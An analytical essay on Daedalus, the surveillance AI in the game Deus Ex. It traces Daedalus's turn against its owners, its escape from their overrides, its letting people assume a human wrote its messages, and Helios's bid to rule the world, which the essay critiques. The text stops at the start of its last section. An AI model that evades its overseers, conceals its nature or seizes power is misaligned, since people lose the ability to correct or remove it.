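# Daedalus in Deus Ex: A Surveillance Program That Becomes an Agent

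## What is Daedalus, and what was it built to do?

Daedalus is a fictional artificial intelligence in *Deus Ex*, a video game that Ion Storm made and Eidos Interactive published in June 2000. In the story, it is a surveillance program whose job, under the name Echelon IV, was to search the world's intercepted messages for subversive ones. It eventually classified its own masters as terrorists and worked against them. The player first meets it as a voice that seems to belong to an anonymous hacker.

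### The game and its factions

The story is usually dated to 2052, and the fan-edited Deus Ex Wiki places it in March of that year. The date is slightly uncertain because *Deus Ex*, an annotated collection of the game's text files, cites other passages that put the action in November 2055 or later. A plague called the Gray Death has ravaged the population, and Ambrosia, the scarce drug that holds it off, seems to reach only officials and a few industry leaders. The player controls JC Denton, a new agent of the United Nations Anti-Terrorist Coalition (UNATCO). UNATCO's main enemies are the National Secessionist Forces (NSF), an armed movement in the United States, and Silhouette, a loose band of French intellectuals and pranksters. Daedalus talks to JC through his infolink, a communication implant in his head that also carries his handlers' voices straight to his brain.

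Majestic 12, a secret organisation under the businessman Bob Page, really controls UNATCO. It used to answer to the Illuminati, a much older secret society, until Page removed the Illuminati's ruling council and took control of Majestic 12 himself. Page's former mentor, Morgan Everett, who designed Daedalus, survived and leads what remains of the Illuminati from hiding in Paris.

Sheldon Pacotti, whom Rock Paper Shotgun's *Deus Ex at 20* names as lead writer, joined the team in June 1999 and wrote most of the dialogue. *Interview with Sheldon Pacotti* (Callaham, 2000) puts the script at about 10,000 lines. When he arrived, the designers had named and sketched nearly all the major characters, and they gave him a story bible with pages for 100 characters, perhaps half of whom reached the finished game. From January 2000, a second writer produced nearly all the text that players read on screens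 and in books.

Accounts of Daedalus differ between the game's dialogue and emails, Prima's official strategy guide, and the *Deus Ex Bible*. The Bible is the developers' background document, and the finished game dropped or contradicted parts of it. Its editors treat it as canon "whenever possible but not necessarily with religious fervor". Where the accounts clash, dialogue from the released game deserves the most weight, though a character in a conspiracy story can be lying or misinformed.

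### Classifiers, tools and agents

A classifier is a program that only sorts inputs into categories, such as "terrorist" and "not terrorist". A spam filter that only labels each email is a classifier.

A tool gives its user information or options and leaves the action to them. For example, a route planner can recommend the motorway, but the driver steers the car.

An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A self-driving car is an agent if it picks a route, steers along it and finds another way when the road is closed. An agent doesn't need consciousness or a personality, and a program can have a pleasant speaking voice without being an agent.

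These words describe what a system does in its setting, so a different word can apply to the same code after someone changes what it is connected to. The label "terrorist" on a screen has no effect until a person or another program acts on it.

### The real ECHELON

The game's writers borrowed the name ECHELON from a real interception network run by the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand under an intelligence pact, the UKUSA Agreement. In early 2000, most of what the public had heard about it was allegation. Studies for the European Parliament's technology-assessment office, STOA, had described a global system under that codename in 1997 and 1999. Schmid (2001) discusses their claims in the introduction to *ECHELON Interception System*, the draft report of the Parliament's later inquiry. The Parliament set up that inquiry on 5 July 2000, about two weeks after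 *Deus Ex* was released, so the writers worked from the rumours rather than the findings. Pacotti told Rock Paper Shotgun that he had been "pilfering" from the shelves of the game's director, Warren Spector, who owned a lot of books about the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service.

According to the European Parliament's *Echelon interception system*, the inquiry committee had no formal proof that the Echelon network existed, but so many statements agreed, including some from American sources, that it considered the network's existence no longer in doubt. In September 2001, the full Parliament adopted the resolution by 367 votes to 154, with 34 abstentions.

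The committee concluded that ECHELON targeted private and commercial communications, but that its technical capabilities were probably far smaller than parts of the press had assumed. The system depended on intercepting satellite traffic, and in busy regions satellites carried only a small share of messages. The number of people available for the final analysis also limited how many of the intercepted messages could be analyzed. The committee judged exhaustive monitoring of all communications impossible in practice because there was too much traffic.

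JC calls the fictional Echelon the surveillance system of the United Nations, whereas the real one belonged to five allied states. The game's Echelon III and Echelon IV also cover more than satellite links. In an essay that players can find at UNATCO, included in the text collection *Deus Ex*, the agent Anna Navarre demands "computer-mediated analysis of every phone call, e-mail, and snail-mail" and says the goal is close.

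### The content-recognition problem

Navarre's programme requires collecting everything and then finding the few messages worth reading, which is harder. Alex Jacobson, who looks after UNATCO's computers, tells JC he has heard that Daedalus was a government project meant to beat "the old content-recognition problem in surveillance" by searching terabytes of intercepted messages for subversive content. Deus Ex Wiki's *Daedalus* reproduces their conversation.

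An invented example shows why the problem is hard to solve even with a very good filter. Suppose a network carries a billion messages a day, and 1,000 of them matter. A filter that catches 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will find 990 messages that matter and raise about ten million false alarms. Roughly one flag in 10,100 is real. If an analyst can check 500 flags a day, checking one day's flags will take about 20,000 analysts, and each will see a message that matters about once every twenty days.

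In general, if *p* is the share of messages that matter, *s* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at one in a million, the second term in the denominator is far larger than the first. Raising the catch rate *s* from 99% to 100% hardly helps, because it adds only ten hits. For even half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate *f* must fall from one in a hundred to about one in a million, without the filter missing more real messages.

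A list of suspicious words can't get anywhere near that. People use alarming words innocently all the time, and people with something to hide avoid them. One of the game's invented newspaper stories, also in *Deus Ex*, happens to be a neat case of a false alarm. A school in Portland sends a pupil, Betty Souza, to a boot camp because she told another student that she knew how to make a bomb. Her parents say that she was discussing a novel from her English class. To tell the two apart, a filter would need to work out what the conversation was about, which is a good deal harder than spotting "bomb". (Encryption is a separate obstacle. UNATCO's own briefing on the NSF admits to minimal success in cracking the group's network, and no amount of skill with content helps with text that the system can't decode.)

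Jacobson says the project "never panned out" and that the government scrapped it after spending a lot of taxpayers' money, but he admits that he got this from anonymous message boards.

### Morpheus and the design of Echelon IV

Everett had a prototype of Daedalus called Morpheus. Deus Ex Wiki's *Morpheus* describes it as a large-scale data-miner and pattern recogniser with a holographic face, which he keeps in a locked room at home, isolated from the network. He used it to entertain guests, who could ask what it had found out about them. The Prima guide traces its original programming to the Echelon surveillance routines and calls it the immediate ancestor of Daedalus. Morpheus tells players who find the room, "I am a prototype of a much larger system." Later games in the series make the artificial newsreader Eliza Cassan an ancestor of Morpheus, but she first appeared in a 2011 prequel,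 so she is not evidence of what the writers meant in 2000.

How Morpheus helped with content recognition is less clear. Deus Ex Wiki credits a "heuristics language" of Everett's that could express the highest and most condensed level of any pyramid of knowledge, but it cites no line from the game. If that is true, the language could have helped, because a program that can reduce a conversation to its subject might be able to tell Betty Souza's novel from a real plot.

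The dialogue is clearer about how the finished system is laid out. Everett contrasts it with earlier surveillance, which was "daemon-based". A daemon is a program that runs in the background on a particular computer until it is needed. He says Daedalus is more distributed, and "a blip of his code runs on every communication device on the planet". The system also has a centre at Area 51, the secret base in Nevada. Sam Carter, UNATCO's armourer, tells JC that the NSA has had the Internet hardwired through the base since the 2030s. Gary Savage, who leads a group of scientists who used to work there, says that nobody can use Internet 3, the network of the day, "without a machine at Area 51 knowing about it".

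Nobody in these exchanges explains how the two parts divide the work. Presumably the scattered pieces gather and pass on data while Area 51 serves as the junction. Either way, the system is hard to remove because the pieces keep running even if someone takes over the junction. Carter makes a similar point late in the game, when he bets that Page's control is "less than absolute" if components of Daedalus are still active.

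Attentive players can spot Daedalus's architecture long before anyone explains it, because an address appears at the bottom of the screen whenever JC logs in to a computer. According to Deus Ex Wiki, every address begins with "Daedalus:Global". The computers' owners include UNATCO, the US Navy, a Hong Kong convenience store, the Illuminati and the NSF, whose rebels apparently use the surveillance system to run their resistance.

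This is hard to reconcile with Jacobson's story of a scrapped project. Everett says that Daedalus replaced the Echelon III network, and Carter recalls that UNATCO knew the Daedalus system "had become unreliable", which suggests it had been in service. Deus Ex Wiki offers a sensible fan interpretation, that the official failure was a cover for a program that worked. In the Prima guide's stranger explanation, the AI convinced its makers that they had failed, then escaped.

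According to Jacobson, Daedalus was built as a classifier, to divide messages into subversive and harmless. After looking at the code, he later adds that its designers made the Echelon kernel (the core of the program) "almost exclusively for collecting data". The *Deus Ex Bible*, as summarised by Deus Ex Wiki, describes broader aims. In it, Everett hopes to predict everything from bad weather to asteroid collisions and the outbreak of war, so as to advise those in power. Page wants a machine that will evaluate what people put on the Internet and recommend, in real time, how to control it. Both are tools by the definition above because a person still decides, but Page's version fits less well. If recommendations arrive at the speed of Internet traffic, the people in charge can't weigh many of them, and approving them all unread is barely deciding. Neither man asks for an agent, and in the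 Bible the program becomes self-aware by accident.

In Vice's *2000's Cyberpunk Adventure Deus Ex Really Did See the Future Coming*, Pacotti recalls that a database with "total awareness" of human activity seemed quite plausible to him, given the web crawlers of the time and the steady growth of computing power. But even while writing lines for Daedalus, he doubted that AI would take the form of a humanlike mind.

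### Who built it?

Everett's claim is the best attested. He tells JC in the released game, "Daedalus is a design of mine," and the Bible also says that he conceived it. But accounts of its construction differ.

In the Bible, Page uses Everett's designs to create Daedalus in laboratories deep under Mount Weather, a government bunker in Virginia. The developers cut Mount Weather from the game and, according to Deus Ex Wiki, Page's part in the creation with it. A plot summary on Deus Ex Wiki, which draws on the strategy guide to the 2003 sequel, says Majestic 12 developed the AI. TheWrap's *Deus Ex*, an article about a later game in the series, credits the Illuminati. Jacobson's message boards attribute Daedalus to the government, and the Prima guide mentions only a "mysterious organization".

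Some of this disagreement may be only about names. Deus Ex Wiki's *Morgan Everett* describes Majestic 12 as the Illuminati's technological division, with Everett among its leaders, before Page's coup, which it dates to 2035. If Daedalus predates the coup, then "the Illuminati built it" and "Majestic 12 built it" could both be true, since both would refer to much the same people. The same page says that Page stole the credit for Everett's AIs, which would explain why outsiders link the program with him, but it gives no source for this. Everett's line to JC gives no date, so it doesn't establish whether Daedalus was built before the coup.

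The claim that Majestic 12 built Daedalus is therefore one version among several, and a writer who uses it should attribute it to the sequel's guide. It is much safer to say that Everett designed Daedalus and that Majestic 12 controlled the surveillance network by the time the game begins. When JC asks whether Daedalus was "an MJ12 tool" that rebelled, Everett disputes that it rebelled but not that it was a tool of MJ12.

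## Why did Daedalus turn against Majestic 12?

Everett gives the clearest explanation in the released game. When JC finds him in Paris and suggests that Daedalus rebelled, Everett replies that it was "more of a pattern-matching error". The program classified Majestic 12 as a terrorist group, alongside the NSF and Silhouette. The notes to Deus Ex Wiki's page on Daedalus include the whole exchange.

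JC realizes that if Daedalus counts one secret society as terrorists, it could easily count another. He asks whether the Illuminati are on the list too and whether Everett is sure of his ally. Instead of answering, Everett says, "What matters to us is that it opposes Majestic 12," and moves on to the military networks that Daedalus will need.

Everett designed Daedalus, so he should know how it sorts people into groups. But he also wants JC's help in making it more powerful, and that help is easier to ask for if Daedalus made a lucky mistake than if it rebelled. He doesn't tell JC how he learned what Daedalus had concluded.

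### Three rules for spotting a terrorist

Everett doesn't reveal the rule Daedalus applied, so it is unclear whether "error" is the right word. The reconstruction below uses a test taken from the short essays on terrorism by Joseph Manderley, the director of UNATCO, in the text collection *Deus Ex*. None of the essays mentions Daedalus.

In "Threat Profiling", Manderley dismisses symbolic attacks, such as the bombing of the Statue of Liberty, as "the recourse of the weak". He argues that true terrorist activity escalates gradually towards acts of war. He has in mind nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, direct assaults on governments, and rogue software that disrupts markets, communications or armies.

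Majestic 12 fits this description well. In the opening scene, Page tells his lieutenant, Walton Simons, that a senator has agreed to Simons's appointment at FEMA, the American emergency-management agency. The senator "didn't really have a choice", because he has the Gray Death and Page has offered him priority for Ambrosia. In New York, Majestic 12 tests chlorine for spreading the virus through water treatment plants. By the time JC reaches Hong Kong, a freighter is carrying a shipment for release into the air over New York, Washington and other cities. Simons wants the weaponised particles in future shipments to be at least 92% effective, rising to 95% within eight weeks. Daedalus turned against Majestic 12 before the freighter sailed, but after Page's deal with the senator and the water tests.

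(Manderley is an awkward authority on the subject. Paul Denton, JC's brother, traced payments of more than 10,000 credits a month to him from companies that Simons controls.)

A rule based on conduct would therefore flag Majestic 12 with higher confidence than the NSF. The NSF raids Liberty Island and takes hostages, but the closest it seems to get to a biological weapon is two stolen canisters that its own members can't identify. Silhouette is harder to classify. According to UNATCO's file, the group prefers "feats of spectacle" to violence, and its most famous stunt was slipping fake commercials into the broadcast of the 2050 World Cup, but the same file links it to the murders of politicians and journalists.

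A list of named enemies gives a different result. UNATCO claims to have identified over 1,250 terrorist organisations, and its "Know Your Enemy" files profile the NSF, Silhouette, the Hong Kong Triads, the Templars and X-51, Savage's group of runaway scientists. Majestic 12 has no file, and the people it pays are unlikely to start one. The author of the Templar file considers whether the group's conduct counts as terrorism, admitting to "some debate" because the Templars use blackmail and extortion instead of guns and bombs, but includes them anyway.

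In practice, Majestic 12 seems to choose its targets by whether they resist authority. Its Paris office keeps a list of people who are at least 85% likely to be engaged in "suspicious or ideologically counterproductive activity", or who score too high on a survey. Agents are to smear these people first and kill them later if necessary. A pamphleteer could easily end up on such a list, but Majestic 12 wouldn't, because it controls the authorities that others are resisting.

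| Rule | Majestic 12 | NSF | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Yes | Yes, on fewer counts | Only if UNATCO's accusations are true |
| Named enemies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to authority | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the conduct rule flags Majestic 12. To flag all three groups Everett names, the program would also have to treat UNATCO's claims about Silhouette as true. So a conduct rule that draws on UNATCO's files fits his account best.

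Those files are bad data, though. The agents with the Paris list have orders to stage the killings so that they implicate organisations on another Majestic 12 list. After the VersaLife building in Hong Kong comes down, taking the evidence of Majestic 12's work there with it, an agent reports to Simons that his side has leaked material blaming JC. The newspapers duly describe a terrorist bombing with 35 dead. Paul even has documents on UNATCO's part in the Statue bombing, the same attack that Manderley uses as an example of what weak groups do. (Simons says that UNATCO was founded after the bombing, so Paul presumably means the people behind it.)

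If Daedalus learned to recognize terrorism from past cases, as "pattern-matching" suggests, some of those cases were probably Majestic 12's own work. Suppose, for illustration, that Majestic 12 staged 30 of the 100 attacks in Silhouette's file. Daedalus would learn to associate terrorism with whatever those 30 have in common, perhaps the source of the money or the kind of messages people sent beforehand. An analyst who saw only the file would keep blaming Silhouette, but Daedalus could also read Majestic 12's messages and would find the same features there.

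### Wrong by whose standard?

Majestic 12 plainly did not intend its surveillance network to flag Majestic 12 itself as terrorists, but the label was correct by both the ordinary meaning of the word and Manderley's definition. Silhouette had already reached a similar conclusion about UNATCO without any AI, and Manderley called the idea "as shocking as it is reprehensible".

The reverse happens when Majestic 12 marks a harmless dissident for death, because the system does what its owners want but misapplies the word "terrorist". One of the game's news stories describes a mistake by both standards. A patrol bot in Paris, which carries a visual database of thousands of wanted people, mistakes three friends walking home from a café for terrorists and shoots them dead. It keeps trying to fire after its ammunition runs out, while a soldier tries to shut it down.

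Everett's word fairly describes Daedalus's departure from what Majestic 12 wanted, but it is misleading if it suggests that a more accurate classifier would have left the group alone. Such a classifier would probably have flagged Majestic 12 sooner. The group needed an exemption for itself, but Everett doesn't mention one, and none appears in the game's emails or books.

This exercise also makes JC's question about the Illuminati seem more reasonable, and Everett had good reason to change the subject. Majestic 12's agents in Paris have orders to eradicate what remains of both Silhouette and the Illuminati, so a program using Majestic 12's list of enemies would flag Everett's side. A program that judged groups by their conduct might well flag it too. In a later mission, a saboteur floods half of Majestic 12's undersea laboratory and releases a computer virus that turns the gun turrets on the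 staff, and Page blames agents of the Illuminati.

### The strategy guide and the Bible

The Prima guide, as quoted on the Deus Ex Wiki, attributes Daedalus's behavior to its nature and doesn't mention a classification error. The world knows Daedalus as an outlaw hacker who avoids openly breaking the law but retaliates when anyone tries to restrict access to data. The hacker is actually an escaped AI whose personality fills the global network. According to the guide, Daedalus naturally believes that "information should be free" because it is "a being of pure information".

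That argument is weak, because being made of something doesn't usually give one strong views on whether it should move freely. The escape also seems to conflict with an email in the game, found at a Majestic 12 laboratory in New York. In it, the security staff report several attempts to hack "the main Daedalus system" and change the door codes as a precaution, so they evidently think they still have a working system to protect.

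The *Deus Ex Bible*, as summarised by Deus Ex Wiki, gives a fuller story. Page didn't realise that his program could learn, and modify itself as it learned, faster than people could follow or control. While sifting through Majestic 12's network, Daedalus discovered that humanity's hardship was growing even though secret societies were supposedly in charge, and that the Gray Death was man-made. It set out to find the source of the virus and a cure, which put it in conflict with Majestic 12.

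It is uncertain how much of this carries over into the finished game. According to Deus Ex Wiki's page on the design documents, the Bible includes some material from later drafts, and the known drafts run from October 1997 to December 1999. The plans changed a great deal in that time. In a postmortem that the text collection reprints, Spector recalls that the design document grew from 300 pages to more than 500 before the team cut it to 270. He describes the backstory as a way of knowing enough about the world to get the small details right. A motive in the Bible may therefore be true of Daedalus in the game without being stated there, or it may be an idea that the team dropped.

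Daedalus gives its reasons in an email that JC receives in Hong Kong, under the subject "Required Objectives". It writes that Majestic 12 "seeks to use force and intimidation to seize absolute control" and engineered the Gray Death virus for that purpose. Daedalus tells JC to find and destroy the Universal Constructor that made the virus. The machine builds intricate materials and devices by combining millions of atoms at once.

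The email doesn't mention freedom of information, which counts against the guide. Its concern with the Gray Death fits the Bible, and so does its remark that Paul "has been an aid to me in this matter". Deus Ex Wiki lists Daedalus's earlier work with Paul as entirely cut from the game, but this line is a trace of it. The order to destroy the Universal Constructor fits the Bible less well, because Everett later tells JC that nobody can produce the cure without one. If Daedalus wanted a cure above all, it would presumably try to capture the machine; destroying it makes more sense if Daedalus had identified a terrorist group and its weapon. This isn't decisive, since Daedalus may not have known what a cure required, or may have seen no way to keep the machine out of Page's hands. Still, the email's phrase "force and intimidation" is close to a dictionary definition of terrorism, and on balance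 the email seems closer to Everett's account than to the other two.

### Did it have goals of its own?

If an engineer at Area 51 corrected the "error" and removed Majestic 12 from the terrorist category, then on Everett's account Daedalus should stop fighting its owners and go back to watching the NSF. The correction would change nothing in the guide's version, because Majestic 12 would still be restricting access to data, or in the Bible's version, because people would still be dying of the plague. Unlike Everett's account, both of these give Daedalus aims that nobody assigned to it.

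But Everett doesn't explain how labeling Majestic 12 a terrorist group led Daedalus to act against it. A classifier would only name the group in a report for someone to read, whereas Daedalus breaks JC out of a cell.

Fans explain Daedalus's turn by an instruction in its programming. According to TV Tropes, it was "specifically programmed to hunt down terrorist groups", and its creators qualified as one. Deus Ex Wiki likewise describes it as programmed to fight terrorist organisations. If so, Daedalus was pursuing the goal its makers gave it, against a target they hadn't expected. But Jacobson describes only a search for subversive messages, and a kernel whose job was almost entirely to collect data. Without such an instruction, something else must explain why Daedalus acted, and the most developed suggestion is the Bible's, that it became self-aware by accident.

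The wiki goes further and claims that Daedalus had no overrides, so its programming always took precedence over its owners' commands. This is an interpretation, since the wiki cites no line from the game and the game's emails and books don't mention overrides for Daedalus. Majestic 12's decision to deploy a replacement, Icarus, supports the claim, because ordering Daedalus to stand down would have been much simpler.

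On the other hand, Majestic 12 builds off switches into almost everything else. JC and Paul carry killswitches, the mechanically augmented agents have phrases that kill them instantly, and the stealth helicopters can be disabled remotely. It would be strange to leave the most important system without one. Perhaps Daedalus had an override that failed, like the soldier's attempt to stop the Paris bot, or one that it rewrote. Or perhaps nobody tried to use it in time. Carter recalls that at UNATCO "no one knew why" the system had become unreliable.

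## What did Daedalus do, and how did it become Helios?

Daedalus could read and send messages and break into some of Majestic 12's computers. It had no body, so it worked against the group mostly through people, several of whom did not know they were dealing with a program.

### Blinding UNATCO

According to the Deus Ex Wiki, Daedalus stopped its surveillance work and locked UNATCO out of the system, leaving the agency and its masters without surveillance. Daedalus could do this alone because it was the surveillance system. The game's dialogue supports this account only loosely, and the closest line is Carter's remark that the system had become unreliable.

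"Blind" is probably too strong a word. In an email in the text collection *Deus Ex*, Simons warns his agent in Hong Kong, Maggie Chow, that JC may be on his way there in a stolen helicopter to meet Tracer Tong, an ally of Paul's. He is right about all of it. Majestic 12 also still has satellite pictures, which one of its agents uses to predict when the plague freighter will dock. But it seems to have lost the ability to keep track of JC. Gunther Hermann, the UNATCO agent hunting him, searches Hong Kong and reports that JC has already left.

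### Getting JC out of his cell

Majestic 12 was holding JC in a secret facility attached to UNATCO's headquarters. Simons had ordered JC's interrogation and no longer cared whether he lived, because the killswitch in his body was already active.

Daedalus arranged his transport first. It wrote to Jock, Paul's pilot in Hong Kong, telling him to return to New York at once "if you have loyalty to your friends". It had secured authorisation for him to fly an SH-187 stealth helicopter out of Majestic 12's own base in the VersaLife building. Daedalus could produce the authorisation by itself because it was only data, but it needed a person to walk into the base and fly the helicopter away. Daedalus had code on every communication device on the planet, but it admitted in the same message that it couldn't tell whether Paul, who was in a Majestic 12 surgery ward, was alive.

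Daedalus also needed help inside UNATCO. After the escape, the French group Silhouette thanks Carter, UNATCO's armourer, for "helping us to compromise UNATCO security protocols" and admits that it doesn't know "the identity of the person or persons calling themselves 'Daedalus'". Silhouette had therefore helped to break into a UN agency on the word of a stranger. Majestic 12's staff noticed part of this and reset the codes for the cells. In their notices, they blame Silhouette for a failed intrusion that scrambled several systems.

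According to the Deus Ex Wiki, Daedalus then attacked the headquarters' systems directly, which let JC out. It guided him through the infolink, much as his UNATCO handlers used to, and told him by email to leave the building because guards were closing in. It could supply directions and door codes, but it needed JC to fetch the data stored in an implant in Paul's body. Once he had it, Daedalus reported, "Datavault image sent to Tracer Tong. Objective complete," and gave him the code for the exit door. These lines appear in The Cutting Room Floor's *Deus Ex/Conversation Comments*, a collection of script lines with the developers' notes.

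The *Deus Ex Bible* planned a closer partnership of this kind with Paul. According to Deus Ex Wiki's summary, Daedalus could advise Paul through his infolink and at times see through his eyes, but it couldn't control him. Paul occasionally got flashes of data from its databanks.

Daedalus tells no obvious lies in its emails to Jock and JC, but it lets them assume a human is writing, and it seems to know what will move each of them. It sends Jock an appeal to friendship and JC, a soldier, a list of objectives.

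### Hong Kong and after

In Hong Kong, Daedalus sends JC to destroy the Universal Constructor. It knows the machine is beneath VersaLife, but it needs someone to go down there. Luckily for JC, one of the scientists, Dr. Lundquist, has found a fault that could make the constructor replicate out of control, and has just installed an emergency shutdown that would destroy it. Anyone with the three-digit code can trigger the shutdown.

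After that, people take over most of the planning. Tong sends JC to New York to see Stanton Dowd, an Illuminati leader who once owned the plague freighter. Once the ship is sunk, JC goes to Paris, where Nicolette DuClare, the daughter of Everett's late partner Beth, brings him and Everett together. Daedalus had helped make this possible by getting JC to Tong, but none of its emails mentions Everett, and by then it was in trouble itself.

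### Icarus

The first sign comes in New York, when Daedalus tells JC over the infolink: "Incorrect inform -- ps -al || attach. Streets clear. No danger." On a Unix computer, "ps -al" lists running programs, and "attach" commonly means connecting to a running program. A developer's note in The Cutting Room Floor suggests that "attach" might be the faint voice of Icarus, the program Majestic 12 had built to replace Daedalus. The finished game doesn't include that voice, and players first hear Icarus in Paris. According to Deus Ex Wiki, UNATCO was about to launch a dragnet for JC, so the message was dangerously wrong. Either Icarus had tampered with it or Daedalus could no longer see what was happening.

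Carter describes Icarus as "the same system with a few modifications". He doesn't list them, but according to the wiki, Page expected this version to be more stable and easier to control. The similarity probably helped Icarus, since it could run on the same machines and do the same job. Icarus spread through the network, displacing Daedalus as it went, and restored UNATCO's surveillance.

JC can follow Icarus's progress in his inbox. In New York he receives a message that repeats "ICARUS IS LOOKING FOR YOU", and a later one says that Icarus has found him and that he should run. In Paris, Icarus calls him about the coming new age and adds, "Too bad you will not be alive to see it." Like Daedalus, Icarus has no body, so Majestic 12's soldiers and robots have to do the killing.

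### Everett's plan and Page's trap

Everett wanted to stop Icarus from destroying Daedalus completely, then use Daedalus to wreck Majestic 12's intelligence apparatus. But Daedalus had almost no weapons. Alex Jacobson, who had left UNATCO and joined Tong, came to help. He told JC that a kernel made for collecting data needed "functionality for memory wipes, thread termination, that kind of thing".

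A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program is working through. Terminating it stops that work, and wiping the memory removes the data needed to resume it. With both abilities, Daedalus could shut Icarus down on a machine instead of just watching it arrive. Daedalus had mostly relied on people to do damage for it, and now two people were giving it the means to do some of it itself.

It also needed a way in, and Everett chose Milnet, the American military network, which Savage's scientists could reach from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. JC helped them fight off a Majestic 12 attack and connected Daedalus through his own infolink. Area 51 could see so much of the network's traffic that the plan baffled Savage, who says, "I don't know what Everett was expecting to accomplish."

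Page had been eavesdropping through the Aquinas Protocol, a new set of rules for how computers exchange data. He had recently unveiled it at a lavish press conference in Washington, where he promised practically free bandwidth and said that Aquinas would carry nearly all the world's network traffic from noon that day. "I was listening to Daedalus all along," he tells JC after springing his trap.

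Page says that JC forgot about Aquinas, but Everett has less of an excuse. In his last email to Beth DuClare, Everett calls the Aquinas protocols "crude, but effective" and refuses to write to her over the Net again. Instead, they would meet in person and arrange the meetings with codes that erased themselves after one use. Yet he sent Daedalus into battle over a network that Page could monitor. He may have thought that the military network was out of Page's reach.

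The two programs merged into a new one, Helios. In the script, Daedalus begins a sentence with "I am..." and then, according to the developer's note, dissolves into static. The dialogue doesn't explain how two warring programs could combine, although it presumably helped that one was a modified copy of the other.

Deus Ex Wiki says Page intended the merger. His boast shows that he was listening and waiting, and JC tells Carter that Page "seemed to think he had won", but neither line shows that he wanted a merger. If he did, he misjudged it badly, because Helios had no intention of working for him. Carter thinks Everett "was making a play for power -- and it backfired", and that description fits Page too.

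### What Helios wants

Helios wants to merge with JC and then govern the world. The fan explanation on TV Tropes is that Helios exists to administer the world efficiently and soon realises that a self-obsessed Page would get in the way. The site treats Helios as an amalgam of Daedalus and Icarus. That description partly fits, since Daedalus had opposed Page and Icarus had been built to keep control, but neither had set out to replace human government.

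JC argues with Helios about this at Area 51. nulltheorem paraphrases most of the exchange in *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*, an essay comparing Helios with a murderous computer in a Harlan Ellison story, so the wording is less certain than that of the emails. Helios argues that people invented democratic institutions because they recognised that they were unfit to govern themselves without some structure. It says that checks and balances were an early decision-making system and that it is a better one, free of human unpredictability. JC replies that democratic competition is valuable even when it is messy, because people work through their disagreements by struggling over them.

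Helios is right that checks and balances reflect a low opinion of rulers. But they work by preventing anyone from holding power alone, and Helios proposes to hold all of it. Nobody could check whether Helios was as objective as it might claim a machine can be, or remove it if it turned out to be wrong, even if it is true that human rulers need watching because they have interests of their own. JC's reply is also weak, because secret societies have been running the democracies for a long time by this point in the story, and the struggle he values may be mostly for show.

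According to nulltheorem, Helios needs JC because it knows it lacks moral judgement and is waiting for a human to supply it. The essay quotes Helios describing itself as isolated and "stagnant", and telling JC, "You will be who you will be. We are our choices." That is a reasonable interpretation of the later conversation, but the waiting is weak evidence, since characters in games often have to wait for the player. Helios also needs JC for a more practical reason, similar to the problem Daedalus had with the helicopter. Before the merger, someone must deactivate the uplink locks and engage the primary router at Area 51, and Helios gets JC to do both.

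### Three endings

JC can do as Helios asks, or follow Tong or Everett. The Deus Ex Wiki describes what each choice requires and what the closing scene shows.

If JC merges with Helios, the two become a single ruler, which the wiki calls omniscient and objective. The merger is attractive because it takes power away from people like Page, who used a plague to get it, and because JC brings a human point of view that Helios would otherwise lack. But the result is a dictatorship, which the wiki describes as "hopefully benevolent". Nobody can vote them out if JC's judgement is poor or Helios ignores it.

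Tong wants to destroy the whole network, so JC cuts the coolant to Area 51's antimatter reactors, disables the safety mechanisms and sets off a meltdown that kills Page and Helios. Because the Internet runs through the base, the explosion also takes down communications around the world. After that, no human or AI can use the network to spy on everybody or control the news. The best objection, from TV Tropes' *YMMV / Deus Ex*, is that Tong has spent much of the game looking for a cure for the Gray Death, and a world without infrastructure can't distribute one in time. Many people would be dying of the plague while they "start again, live in villages", as Tong puts it in the closing scene.

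Everett's plan would cause the least upheaval. JC destroys the four reactors that protect Page, kills him, and joins the Illuminati. In a line written for players who miss his main speech, Everett says that they should kill Page "but preserve the power apparatus". The networks would stay up, the cure could go out, and the Illuminati would govern with centuries of experience. But Everett promises to rule "in secret, with an invisible hand", so the public would have no more say than before. He also trained Page and ignored warnings about him. Everett says Page "added nothing to the core design" of the virus, which came out of Everett's own research. He keeps his old mentor, Lucius DeBeers, alive in a tank for advice, with no plan to revive him. Deus Ex Wiki reports that the designer Harvey Smith meant this to show that even the game's "good guys" aren't innocent.

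Tong's plan seems the hardest of the three to defend while the plague is still spreading. The choice between the other two depends on whether one prefers a ruler known to be untrustworthy or an unknown one.

The game doesn't rank its endings. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Warren Spector on Deus Ex, 20 years on*, Spector says that books and films convey what their authors think, but a game can "set up a situation and let players decide for themselves". He admits that making players pick from a few endings was "kind of lame", but he was delighted to find people still arguing nearly two decades later about whether free will was worth a dark age, or whether peace was worth losing free will.

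Spector originally wanted a fourth ending in which JC sides with Page, but the team ran out of time. A trace of that ending remains at Area 51, where Page tries to save himself by offering JC control of Europe.

The 2003 sequel, *Invisible War*, combines the original game's three endings. According to its official guide, JC destroyed the telecommunications infrastructure, merged with Helios, and meant to rebuild society with the Illuminati. None of this went as planned. The merger left him in something like a coma, the loss of communications caused a worldwide Collapse, and the Illuminati lost their means of control. This account changes the original somewhat, because Tong's ending destroys Helios.

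### Adam, Ada and Daedalus

In the earliest known version of the story, the helper and the dictator were one character, an AI called Adam. He appears in *Shooter: Majestic Revelations*, a concept that preceded *Deus Ex*. According to Deus Ex Wiki, Adam sends Paul a cryptic code, much as Daedalus later sends messages to JC. Adam also wants to rule the world, and the hero finally confronts him on a space station named Helios, where he can choose to merge with the AI.

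Adam was then replaced by Ada, the planned final enemy, whom players would have had to stop on a moon base. The *Deus Ex Bible* describes Ada as an AI that wanted to become a "benevolent" world dictator (quotation marks in the original). When the team dropped the moon mission, it reused some of the level designs for Area 51. Daedalus and Helios took over Ada's role in the story, and Helios, the AI that JC can merge with, got its name from Adam's space station.

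The Bible mentions Ada in only one note, so it is hard to say how much of Adam's helpful side survived in her. The link between Ada and Daedalus is firmer. Deus Ex Wiki notes that a design document describes the NSF as "Daedelusmantly opposed to martial law", apparently because someone replaced every "Ada" with "Daedelus", the early spelling, even inside the word "adamantly".

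## How well does the story match what is known about tools becoming agents?

Daedalus labels Majestic 12 as terrorists and then acts against them, two steps that real software usually keeps separate. Everett's "pattern-matching error" explains only why it applied the label.

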